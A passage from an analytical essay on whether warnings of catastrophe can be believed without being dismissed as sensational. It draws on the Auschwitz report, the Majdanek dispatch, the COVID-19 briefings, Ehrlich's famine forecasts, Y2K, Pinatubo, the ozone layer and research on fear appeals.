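Rudolf Vrba and Alfred Wetzler, two young Slovak Jews, escaped from Auschwitz in April 1944 by hiding under a pile of planks until the guards stopped searching. They had worked as clerks in the camp and memorised the dates, sizes and origins of the transports. When they reached Slovakia, they told their stories separately to Jewish leaders, who judged the accounts reliable and combined them into a report of about forty pages by 26 April.

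The Vrba-Wetzler report on Auschwitz described the position of the fences, the gas chambers that looked like bath houses, and the number of people murdered from each country. Maria Szekely, who translated it in Budapest, thought it read "as if the authors simply wrote about how one should bake bread". Despite its sober tone, the report overstated the number of victims. It gave a total of about 1,765,000 dead in two years, whereas historians now estimate about 1.1 million over the camp's whole existence. The people who believed the report were still right that mass murder was taking place there.

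The report was also the closest thing in these years to an advance warning. Vrba had seen preparations at the camp for the Jews of Hungary before the Germans began deporting them, and he later wrote that it was "no longer a question of reporting a crime, but of preventing one". The first train left Hungary on 15 May, at least a week after copies of the report reached Budapest.

Most of the people in danger never saw the report. Rudolf Kastner, a Zionist leader in Budapest, received a copy and kept it secret. Jewish leaders justified the silence by saying they feared panic, and Kastner was also negotiating with the Gestapo to trade Jewish lives for goods and money. When Alexander Nathan tried to read from a report about Auschwitz to a Jewish labour unit, the men called him a defeatist and a traitor and threatened to turn him in. This is one of the few recorded cases of victims hearing the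 warning. But the men could do little in response, and people may find a warning harder to accept when they cannot act on it.

Other readers believed the report at once. In Switzerland, Allen Dulles, who ran American intelligence there, had apparently seen only a brief telegram summarising it. When a British journalist gave him the full text, he read it on the spot, visibly shocked, and said, "One has to do something immediately." Georges Mantello, a businessman working as a diplomat for El Salvador, copied and circulated the report, and within days the Swiss press had run 383 articles about Auschwitz. The Pope and the King of Sweden sent messages to Hungary's regent, Miklós Horthy, and the United States threatened the country.

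Horthy responded more slowly. When a Calvinist bishop, László Ravasz, told him in late May that the Jews were being mistreated, Horthy answered that the Germans only wanted workers, and became angry when Ravasz insisted. He had the report by early June at the latest and soon complained to his prime minister about brutality, but he did not stop the deportations until 6 July. By 8 July the Germans and their Hungarian helpers had deported 437,402 people. The Jews of Budapest were still in the city, and although Hungarian fascists murdered many of them later that year, most survived. Although Horthy knew what the trains were for, Baron attributes his decision to stop them largely to foreign pressure and to his belief that Germany was about to lose.

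In Washington, Pehle took a proposal to bomb the railway lines to John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, on 24 June. The War Department answered that this would divert aircraft from decisive operations, and McCloy gave instructions to "kill" it. American officials in Switzerland had sent Washington only summaries of the report, and Pehle's board did not receive the full text until 1 November. The full text shocked Pehle into trying again, but McCloy still refused.

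Baron thinks the report had its greatest effect when people read it in full, and the reactions of Dulles and Pehle support him. But they are only two men, and both had heard the outline from other sources before they read the full text, so the repetition may have contributed as much as the detail.

### The dispatch from Majdanek

The Red Army captured the Majdanek camp, in eastern Poland, on 23 July 1944. Alexander Werth, a British journalist, toured it in August and sent the BBC a detailed report, which it refused to use. He later wrote that the BBC "thought it was a Russian propaganda stunt" and changed its mind only when Buchenwald, Dachau and Belsen came to light in the west (WW2 Today, *'Unbelievable' horror of Majanek*).

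The BBC refused Alexander Werth's 1944 report on the Majdanek death camp, although its tone was calm. Werth wrote that his first feeling was surprise, because the place "looked singularly harmless from outside". The barracks were a soft green, and he thought the gas chambers could have passed for a row of garages if their doors had been wider. By his account, the BBC distrusted the Soviet officials who had shown him round. It had some reason to, because the Soviet government was then blaming the Germans for its own massacre of Polish officers at Katyn.

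The BBC had also broadcast Karski's horrifying account of the death trains the summer before. It seems to have turned down Werth's report because of its source, which is a problem for an argument about wording. Werth could not have made Soviet guides more trustworthy by describing the camp differently, but an independent witness might have got the same words on the air.

### Koestler and Arendt on disbelief

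Arthur Koestler, a Hungarian-born novelist living in London, prepared Karski's story for the BBC. He found the script almost impossible to write, confiding that he was "paralyzed" by the feeling that "the facts are so horrible that nobody will believe them". In October 1943 the magazine Horizon published part of his new novel, which described the Germans gassing Jews in trucks, and readers wrote in to say they doubted it. The editor advised them to read the text of the broadcast.

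Koestler set out his explanation in *The Nightmare That Is a Reality*, an essay published in the New York Times Magazine on 9 January 1944 and reprinted in a book the next year as *On Disbelieving Atrocities*. He argued that belief has degrees of intensity, though people talk as if they either believe a thing or do not, and that distance and magnitude both weaken it. A dog run over by a car upsets our digestion, he wrote, while a million Jews killed in Poland cause "but a moderate uneasiness". Psychologists have since studied this numbness to large numbers in experiments. Koestler also thought that people live on two planes, a trivial one and a tragic one, and that the truths of the tragic plane look like "romantic nonsense" from the trivial one.

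Koestler's best evidence came from his own lectures. For three years he had spoken to British troops about the camps, and he found that he could convince them for an hour, but within a week they were shrugging it off again. This differs from the problem in the argument about wording. According to Premise 4, a true picture looks out of proportion when people first hear it, but Koestler's soldiers believed it at first and their belief then faded. If he was right, a speaker can convey severity, but the effect wears off, and the remedy would be to repeat the message. He recommended that everyone spend two minutes a day imagining themselves among the victims. A publisher he knew had done this for twenty minutes before every speech and had great command of his audiences, but he broke down after a year.

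Koestler's more famous evidence is poor. He wrote that nine out of ten Americans, when asked whether the Nazis committed atrocities, had dismissed it all as propaganda lies. He got this figure from a journalist's description of an opinion survey that Koestler did not identify, so it should not count as a measurement. His remark in *The Yogi and the Commissar* (1945) that the camps were about as real to ordinary Britons as the Loch Ness monster is also an impression, though an informed one.

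In *The Concentration Camps* (1948), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that people who intend to commit crimes will find it expedient to do so on "the vastest, most improbable scale", because the immensity of the crime guarantees that hearers believe the murderers' denials more readily than the victims' accounts. The Nazis, she wrote, had understood this. People also disbelieved the Nazis' own repeated announcements that they would exterminate the Jews like bedbugs.

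The sceptics' rule about extraordinary claims helps the perpetrator here, because a hearer who thinks a crime almost impossible will ask the victim for a great deal of proof and the murderer for very little. But "guarantees" is too strong, since Dulles and the Swiss editors believed Vrba and Wetzler, who were victims. Her explanation also requires someone to issue denials, so it applies to a company hiding a defect but not to an earthquake.

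Arendt said that the disbelief outlasted the war. Despite "overwhelming proofs", people still distrusted anyone who wrote about the camps, and survivors sometimes doubted their own memories. If she was right, Premise 4 overstates the importance of timing, since people could by then compare the reports with what had happened, and some still doubted them.

### Disbelief and unwillingness to help

Only people who heard the truth and called it exaggerated are evidence for the argument about wording. The newspapers of mid-1942 and the BBC in 1944 are examples, and perhaps Selborne is too. Kastner is not, because he took the report seriously enough to hide it. Nor are the Allied governments as a whole, since they had affirmed the facts in a declaration in December 1942. That declaration contradicts the Allied leaders who, according to The Spectator, saw the camps at the end of the war and excused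 their inaction by saying that nobody had told them.

Baron writes that McCloy was not persuaded the stories were true, but also that his department consistently opposed using military forces for rescue, so he might well have refused even if he had believed them. Someone who has already decided not to act also has a motive for doubting a report, since he has less obligation to act on one he doubts.

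Facing History & Ourselves' *The Difference between Knowing and Believing* quotes Karski as saying that nobody had believed the earlier witnesses either, "not because of ill will" but because the facts were beyond the human imagination. PBS's *Disbelief of Atrocities* judges his listeners more harshly, saying that most "either didn't believe him, or didn't want to". Some thought it made no sense for practical Germans to kill skilled workers in the middle of a war. A speaker could have tried to correct that honest mistake about what the Nazis wanted, but isolationists and antisemites were prejudiced about who was speaking, and suspected that Jews were inventing horrors to draw America into the fighting.

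The historian William Rubinstein claims that no Allied action, given what people knew and proposed at the time, could have saved any of the Jews who died. If he is right, the Allies' inaction is weak evidence that they disbelieved the reports or were indifferent to them. Baron wrote his article to dispute this view. The deportations from Hungary ended after foreign governments protested, which suggests that earlier protests might have saved more people.

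These cases apply only partly to forecasts. Much of the doubt in these years came from the propaganda of the First World War and from distrust of the Soviet Union, and a hydrologist warning about a dam in peacetime faces neither. But people also struggled to imagine what was reported, and for that reason they seem likely to doubt a forecaster even more than an eyewitness who had dates and figures.

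The Auschwitz report does not settle whether a warning can convey the severity of a catastrophe without being called sensational. Several readers understood the severity and did not think the report sensational. If most of the intended audience had responded that way, it would have refuted the claim that such a warning is impossible. But Vrba most wanted the report to reach the Jews of Hungary, and hardly any of them had the chance to read it.

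### Forecasts from the 1930s

To find real forecasts, one has to look before the war. In 1975 the Israeli historian Jacob Katz concluded that the Holocaust was not predictable. The historian Bernard Wasserstein writes in The Jewish Chronicle that most historians now think the Nazis decided on mass murder only in the second half of 1941, and that it is hard to see how anyone could have foreseen a crime "that the criminals themselves had not yet resolved upon".

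Some people predicted the mass murder of Jews before it began. In the spring of 1933 Jacob Lestchinsky, an analyst of Jewish society, reported from Berlin that the Nazis aimed at "a mass slaughter of Jews". In August 1939, six days before the invasion of Poland, the historian Simon Dubnow wrote of Hitler's "extermination-system". Leon Trotsky, the exiled Russian revolutionary, wrote in December 1938 that even if no war came, the worldwide turn to reaction would mean "with certainty the physical extermination of the Jews". Geras, in *Marxists before the Holocaust*, calls Trotsky's prediction astonishing because he shares the common view that the disaster was not really predictable.

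Trotsky had no grounds for "certainty", whatever happened afterwards, but a warning does not need it. By 1938 there was good evidence that something terrible might happen to the Jews of Europe, which is all Premise 1 requires, even if nobody could have foreseen the gas chambers. Katz's "no" answers a more demanding question than whether such evidence existed.

People often name Vladimir Jabotinsky, who led the right-wing Revisionist branch of Zionism, as the prophet nobody heeded. In testimony quoted by The Tower, he warned of "an elemental calamity" and said "we have got to save millions". In 1936 he published a plan to move a large part of the Jewish population of Poland, Hungary and Romania to Palestine over ten years. PJ Media's *Restoring the Record* (2012) describes how mainstream Jewish leaders savaged him for "evacuationism". Chaim Weizmann, the head of the World Zionist Organization,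 opposed the plan, and the British vetoed it.

Jabotinsky's admirers also credit him with a speech in Warsaw in the summer of 1938 that foretold the Holocaust. PJ Media treats the speech as genuine, but *On the posthumous invention of Jabotinsky's well-known annihilation prophecy* (2024) argues that his followers invented the prophecy after his death. Katz thought that even Jabotinsky's most apocalyptic language referred to worsening economic, social and political measures against the Jews of Poland. According to Shavit (2005), in *Qui criait au loup ?*, Jabotinsky alternated between well-founded worry about the Jews and a catastrophic underestimate of Germany's plans for war. *Revisionist Criticism of the Yishuv Leadership During the Holocaust* describes a study that rejects the claim that he was the only Zionist leader to anticipate the Holocaust.

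Jabotinsky was right that millions of people needed to leave, but largely wrong about what would happen to them if they stayed. His opponents were arguing against his plan for a mass evacuation to Palestine, which they could have opposed even if they accepted everything he said about the danger. The disputed speech, if authentic, would be much better evidence for the argument about wording, because it would show an audience ignoring a precise forecast. That may be part of why people repeat it.

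Many of the Jews who heard the gloomier forecasts of the 1930s did not need persuading. Others did need it, like the father of the sociologist Norbert Elias, who went home to Breslau in 1938 saying he had never done anything wrong and asking what the Nazis could do to him. But more than half the Jews of Germany and Austria fled between 1933 and 1939, and Wasserstein thinks many more would have gone if other countries had let them in. In Romania in May 1938, the diarist Emil Dorian wrote that all the Jews he knew talked endlessly of leaving but nobody moved, "since there is nowhere to go".

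## Warnings of disease, climate and other disasters

Lists of famous ignored warnings include only warnings that were right and that people ignored, so they make it look as if people never heed accurate warnings. Suppose engineers warn the owners of 100 dams, 20 of which are unsafe. The owners repair 10 of the unsafe dams and ignore the other 90 warnings, so 10 dams fail. Anyone who studies only the failures will find that the owner ignored the engineers every time, although owners acted on half of the accurate warnings. They will also miss the 80 owners who ignored a warning and lost nothing.

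A fairer selection includes warnings that came true, warnings that did not, an expensive prevention campaign that people still argue about, and cases where people acted in time. These cases are all well known too, so they cannot show how often severe warnings fail. But one clear success would refute the claim that no severe warning can succeed.

### COVID-19 in early 2020

On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, who ran the CDC's centre for respiratory diseases, told reporters that she expected the new coronavirus to spread in American communities. The United States then had 14 confirmed cases, not counting people flown home from China and a cruise ship. According to the CDC (2020) transcript, she said that the question was now when this would happen and how many people would become severely ill, and that "disruption to everyday life may be severe". She had told her children that they were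 not at risk yet but that the family needed to prepare, and she had asked the local school superintendent about plans for closures. When a reporter remarked that she sounded much more urgent than before, she answered that nobody knew whether the spread would be reasonably mild or very severe.

President Trump blamed the CDC for "extreme warnings" that he believed had "spooked investors", according to Salon (2020), citing The Washington Post. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 900 points that Tuesday, but it had already fallen by more than 1,000 on Monday, before Messonnier spoke. Trump called Alex Azar, the health secretary, and raged that Messonnier had scared people, according to Business Insider, citing The New York Times. Azar called the virus "contained" the same day, according to The Hill's *Trump threatened to fire CDC’s chief of respiratory diseases in February*.

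A Democratic-led House panel, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, found that the CDC's telephone briefings soon stopped and did not resume until mid-June. But the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told Congress in June that Messonnier "has not been sidelined", according to The Washington Times (2020). Messonnier also testified that nobody had told her to tone down her language.

In the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Nancy Messonnier* (2021), Messonnier says that a second briefing, held by Azar and other officials on the afternoon of 25 February, covered many of the same facts as hers but perhaps did not convey the same urgency. She and her team had decided that she should talk about her own family because her earlier statements, which had also told people to prepare, had not connected with the public.

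If she is right, the same wording conveyed the severity and drew the charge of sensationalism, as we would expect from the argument. But she was judging her own success, and the complaints came from a president worried about the stock market, so we can't tell from them whether most of the people who heard her thought she was exaggerating.

The next day, CDC identified the first American case with no link to travel. Typing Monkeys' *Calm-mongering*, a blog post hostile to official reassurance, puts the later toll at 1.2 million confirmed deaths in the United States. It also cites an article from March 2020 that predicted 500 American deaths and dismissed the "common claim" that there could be a million as far too high. The article's author later corrected the 500 figure upwards. The author had thought a roughly correct number was out of proportion, much as we would expect from Premise 4.

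Few officials were as blunt as Messonnier. In *COVID-19 Risk Communication Q&A*, Sandman (2020) wrote that experts who knew a severe pandemic was a distinct possibility mostly chose to reassure people. He suspected that after the false alarms over bird flu and the mild swine flu of 2009, they feared that COVID-19 would fizzle too and that critics would again accuse them of alarmism, so they "held their fire". This is an informed guess about their motives. WHO did say openly that it was avoiding calling the virus SARS partly because the name might create unnecessary fear, especially in Asia.

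Other warnings failed without anyone calling them sensational. Joi (2026), in *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?*, interviewed Nikki Ikani, who studies how institutions handle warnings. Ikani pointed to two British pandemic exercises in 2016, Alice and Cygnus, whose organisers reported bluntly that the country was ill-prepared. Planners still prepared mainly for flu. In her account, officials often soften an accurate warning and bundle it with other information as they pass it upwards, so it has little urgency left when it reaches someone with the power to act. Wording the original warning better would help only if officials kept that wording as they passed it on.

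### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes the prediction that followed, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". A later edition, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), extended the forecast to the 1980s.

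Ehrlich was less certain later in the book. He wrote that the amount of food available tomorrow was "open to debate", according to a passage from the first edition reproduced by American Vision, a Christian advocacy site. He wrote that massive famines would come by the early 1980s if the pessimists were right, and he thought most of the evidence so far was on their side. Readers who remembered only the opening would have missed this qualification. His other forecasts were just as extreme. According to The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World*, he predicted that American life expectancy would fall to 42 years by 1980.

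Famines killed many people in Bangladesh and Ethiopia in those decades, but not on the scale he described. Reason reports that the world's annual death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and the share of people in developing countries who were undernourished fell from 37 percent around 1970 to 8.2 percent in 2024.

A large American audience took Ehrlich's extreme warning seriously, although mass starvation was far outside its ordinary experience. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* says that readers ignored his book at first but eventually bought millions of copies. The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that the book had sold more than two million copies and gone through 20 reprints by 1971, and that Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. Many critics were attacking him fiercely by the early 1970s,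 and they were right about the famines. Still, the
 public's response is hard to reconcile with Premises 4 and 5 unless they allow a great many exceptions.

The false alarm also did harm beyond the loss of trust. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* called for population control in the United States, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". The writer Charles Mann, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, describes programmes abroad that Ehrlich's ideas helped to inspire. In Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea and elsewhere, health workers' pay depended on how many contraceptive devices they inserted, and programmes in several countries sterilised millions of people, often coercively. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) objects to a tribute in a leading scientific journal that called him a "visionary" without mentioning his support for coercive sterilisation in India.

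Ehrlich never gave up his main claim. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and his wife Anne described the original book's basic message as even more important than it had been forty years earlier. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* is sympathetic, calling the warnings overstated but at least plausible at the time.

Paul Ehrlich could not defend his famine forecast with the preparedness paradox, in which a warning looks wrong because people acted on it. Plant breeders and farmers raised harvests enormously, but he had written that no crash programme could prevent the famines. If he had warned that hundreds of millions would starve unless harvests rose quickly, the larger harvests would not have contradicted him. He did at least accept one clear test, betting the economist Julian Simon that five metals of Ehrlich's choosing would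 become more expensive between 1980 and 1990. Their combined price fell by more than half after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford said on television that there was "a very real possibility" of an epidemic the next winter. He asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

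Ford hedged his statement, but his health secretary, David Mathews, had not hedged in a note to the budget director. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg commissioned by a later health secretary, reproduces the note, in which Mathews wrote that, on current projections, "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". Nobody had made such a projection. Scientists had said that the virus might spread and might be as deadly as the 1918 strain, and Mathews presented both possibilities as a forecast.

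Some critics accused Ford of playing election-year politics, since he had lost a primary to Ronald Reagan the day before his announcement. Others agreed that there was a risk but wanted to stockpile the vaccine until the virus appeared somewhere else, which it never did. Health workers vaccinated about 45 million people before officials suspended the campaign in December, because the vaccine seemed to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in roughly one extra person per 100,000, or about 450 people in total.

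The outcome alone does not show that the warning was foolish, since even a small chance of a million deaths would have justified considerable precaution. A better criticism, from Neustadt and Fineberg, is that officials treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. A stockpile would have preserved much of the protection without the injuries. Someone could therefore accept the warning in full and still think the response was excessive.

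### The Y2K computer fault

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, publicised the problem in a 1993 article called *Doomsday 2000*. By 1999 the economist Edward Yardeni was putting the chance of a worldwide recession at 70 percent, and some Americans were stockpiling supplies for a collapse of society.

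Others thought the danger was exaggerated. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, examined Cambridge University's systems and published his conclusions as *The Millennium Bug: Reasons Not to Panic* (1999). Governments and companies nevertheless spent about $300 billion or more on repairs.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and no recession could be blamed on the millennium bug. American intelligence agencies lost the use of some satellites for several days, and a laboratory in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. These failures show that the fault was real, but not that it would have caused a catastrophe.

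Some people say the repairs were largely unnecessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that countries such as Italy and Russia, along with many small businesses, started late or did little, yet had no more trouble than anyone else. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the repairs, has answered that engineers found and fixed many serious faults beforehand. Countries that did little also depended less on computers and could use software that manufacturers had already corrected for everyone.

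If so, the comparison understates what the repairs achieved. Both men could be largely right, since it made sense to repair a bank's central systems in advance, while a small office could often wait to see what broke. Quiggin's evidence undermines the forecasts of general collapse, because they covered countries that barely prepared.

### Mount Pinatubo and the ozone layer

Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, had been quiet for about 500 years when steam began exploding from it in April 1991. Filipino and American volcanologists set up five alert levels based on how soon an eruption could be expected. On 5 June they announced level 3, meaning that a major eruption was possible within two weeks, and on 7 June level 4, meaning within 24 hours. The commanders of Clark Air Base evacuated about 14,500 people on 10 June, and tens of thousands of Filipinos also left. The volcano exploded on 15 June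 in one of the largest eruptions of the century. Several hundred people died, many when roofs collapsed under wet ash, but the US Geological Survey estimates that the warnings saved at least 5,000 lives.

By the volcanologists' own accounts, some officials and residents thought they were exaggerating. The volcanologists showed officials and villagers a video by their French colleagues Maurice and Katia Krafft, with footage of what eruptions had done to towns elsewhere, and credited it with persuading many doubters. The ground tremors and visible steam and ash also helped. Two of the team's leaders, Chris Newhall and Raymundo Punongbayan, later titled their account of the episode *The Narrow Margin of Successful Volcanic-Risk Mitigation* (1996).

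People had no such signs when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The industry made the charge that the argument predicts. In 1975 the trade magazine *Chemical Week* quoted the chairman of DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, as calling the theory "a science fiction tale". Another trade magazine speculated that Rowland was a Soviet agent.

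Many other people accepted the warning. Americans bought fewer aerosol sprays before any national ban, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had disappeared. The US Environmental Protection Agency soon warned that, without controls, Americans alive then or born by 2075 would suffer over 150 million extra cases of skin cancer and over 3 million extra deaths. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic hole, and the US Senate approved it 83 to 0. In a 2009 simulation, Paul Newman and colleagues found that unchecked growth in CFCs would have destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Instead, the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

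Both warnings therefore drew accusations of exaggeration, which supports the weak claim that someone always objects. But they are much harder to reconcile with the impossibility claim, because people rarely abandon their homes, or vote unanimously to restrict a profitable industry, over a warning that most of them consider sensational. The record does not strictly refute that claim, since nobody surveyed villagers near Pinatubo or American senators about how severe they thought the harm would be and whether the warning exaggerated it.

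Defenders of the claim can reply that these harms were easier to grasp than human extinction, since most people knew someone with cancer and the Kraffts could film other volcanoes. Acting on the warnings was also fairly easy, because chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs and villagers could hope to go home. Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them concedes that the obstacle comes from features of particular catastrophes rather than from catastrophe in general.

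### Scientists who understate

If anything, the ozone scientists had been too cautious. In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated that CFCs would eventually reduce the world's ozone by only 2 to 4 percent, and no one had predicted the Antarctic hole. These scientists underestimated the danger because they had missed some of the chemistry, but others may understate a danger to avoid being called alarmist.

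In *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise* (2007), the American climate scientist James Hansen discussed the reaction to John Mercer, a glaciologist who warned in 1978 that warming could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate. Hansen recalled that researchers who suggested Mercer was alarmist seemed more authoritative, and he thought that people who played down the danger did better at getting research money. He also wrote that the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his own group after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, and that the department specifically criticised the paper.

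Hansen thought reticence was still distorting forecasts of sea level. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had just projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, leaving out any future acceleration in the flow of ice because scientists could not yet model it. Hansen gave an example in which melting ice sheets add 1 centimetre in the decade from 2005 and the amount doubles every decade. The additions of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 centimetres total about 5 metres by 2095. He admitted he could not prove the doubling time.

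The IPCC's 2021 report projected a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions are very high, and did not rule out a rise of about 2 metres. So Hansen was right that the earlier range was too low and should not have reassured people, but his own illustrative figure now looks much too high.

In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared forecasts with what happened later. They concluded that scientists had underestimated important effects of warming more often than they had overestimated them, especially in the IPCC's reports on physical science. Their detailed cases included the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the loss of ozone over the Arctic. They attributed the bias partly to scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion, which make a dramatic result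 look less credible to scientists than a dull one. A scientist who has absorbed those norms might understate a danger even if she has no reason to fear that outside critics will accuse her of alarmism.

Temperature forecasts fit the pattern of understatement less well. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming observed afterwards, and 14 were consistent once the researchers corrected for wrong guesses about emissions and other influences on the climate. Hansen's main projection from 1988 overestimated warming, largely because of such wrong guesses. The IPCC has also overstated dangers, most notoriously in 2007, when it wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it later withdrew. The evidence for understatement is therefore fairly good for ice, where the physics was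 poorly understood and scientists had more room to be cautious, but weak for climate science as a whole.

### The record of predicted apocalypses

Sceptics think exaggeration is the more common fault in forecasts of the end of civilisation. Palladium begins its history of such forecasts after the First World War, when writers and politicians expected new weapons to destroy European civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that bombing would destroy it. The Second World War was terrible, but by Palladium's estimate it killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and Hiroshima regained its pre-war population in about a decade. People later feared worldwide fallout, mass starvation, the exhaustion of metals and fuels, nuclear winter, an uninhabitably hot planet and now AI.

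Palladium describes a common mechanism. Careful thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and journalists and activists drop the remaining caveats. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original reasoning. This matches Ehrlich's career well. It is also a reason to be careful about dates, since the step from "possible" to "soon" is often the least supported.

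But the list mixes several kinds of case. Nuclear powers have not fought a nuclear war, so forecasts of its effects are untested. Palladium itself says that wealthy countries solved most of their pollution problems by requiring industry to install new equipment, and it counts the replacement of CFCs among the successes. Those warnings belong with Pinatubo, where people acted, and not with Ehrlich's famines. The list also shares a defect with lists of famous ignored warnings, because it selects cases by how they ended. Civilisation still exists, so every prediction that it would be destroyed by now must have failed.

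Some people who worry about extinction go further and argue that the record of failed predictions is worthless as evidence. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so survivors will find that every such prediction has failed, however dangerous the world is. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) used the term "anthropic shadow" for a related effect, in which observers tend to underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have prevented them from existing.

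How much this matters depends on whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose humanity has survived five inventions, and someone thinks it equally likely that all five had a 50 percent chance each of killing everyone or that all five had a 1 percent chance each. The chance of surviving all five is about 3 percent in the dangerous case and 95 percent in the safe one. Counting survival as evidence lowers the probability of the dangerous case from 50 percent to about 3 percent. If survival does not count, because no one would be alive to observe extinction, the probability stays at 50 percent.

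Survival probably should count as evidence about past warnings. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a large firing squad because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, likewise argues that people should not discount their survival merely because they could not have observed the alternative. That reason for discounting survival also applies only to extinction and perhaps the collapse of civilisation. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, many others would have lived to observe it.

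Humanity's survival counts most against people who were nearly certain of doom. If five inventions each had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all five about 77 percent of the time, so surviving them is only weak evidence that warnings of a 5 percent chance were exaggerated.

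## Experiments on severe messages

Experimenters have hardly ever shown people a severe message and asked them both how bad the outcome would be and whether the message exaggerates. They have usually measured whether people believed, feared or obeyed the message. By those measures, severe messages about familiar dangers mostly do somewhat better than mild ones.

### Whether frightening messages persuade

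Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles covering 27,372 people. In a typical experiment, one group read or watched something frightening about smoking or drunk driving, while another got a milder message or none. The researchers then compared the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour. People who got the more frightening message ended up closer to what it recommended, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This is a modest effect, meaning that the average person in the frightening condition would be ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group.

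Messages that also assured people that they could do what was recommended, or that doing it would protect them, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without this assurance. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average, although several theories predict that frightening people without offering them a way to avoid the danger will backfire. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reached a less favourable conclusion from a narrower set of experiments, which varied both the threat and the assurance and measured what people did. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act on it.

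The comparison between moderate and high levels of fear matters more for anyone deciding how blunt to be. Only 21 samples allowed it, and the difference was -0.05, with an interval from -0.34 to 0.24. Making an already frightening message more frightening will probably add little persuasion. But the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss, so this result does not settle the dispute between people who favour bluntness and those who favour restraint.

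Frightening people is much easier than persuading them. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the frightening messages raised it by one standard deviation. Effects on behaviour are also less certain than effects on opinion. For road safety, the average effect was 0.11, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 1990 to 2011, likewise found that threatening messages frightened drivers without clearly changing how they drove. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one article measured behaviour. In that study, as many people got a tetanus vaccination after seeing an ordinary flipchart as after seeing a frightening one.

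Experts still disagree about whether to use fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), the CDC favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American group that campaigns against drug abuse, considers them ineffective.

These averages are weaker evidence against the majority claim than they look. Suppose 60 percent of an audience dismiss a message as scaremongering and do not change, while the other 40 percent move by 0.7 standard deviations. The average effect is 0.28, almost exactly what Tannenbaum and colleagues found. A message can therefore persuade on average even if most of its audience think it is sensational. The results do rule out the idea that severe messages generally make audiences as a whole less willing to listen.

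### Whether they provoke disbelief

One of the first experiments on fear appeals seemed to show that they drive people away. Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach (1953) gave American high-school students one of three lectures on tooth decay. By the students' own reports, the mildest lecture improved the dental habits of a net 36 percent of its audience, and the most frightening one only 8 percent. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach described: people stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or play down the threat. Those who turn on the speaker may well accuse him or her of sensationalism. Later experiments have not generally repeated these results, as the comparison of moderate and high fear shows, but people do sometimes react in these ways.

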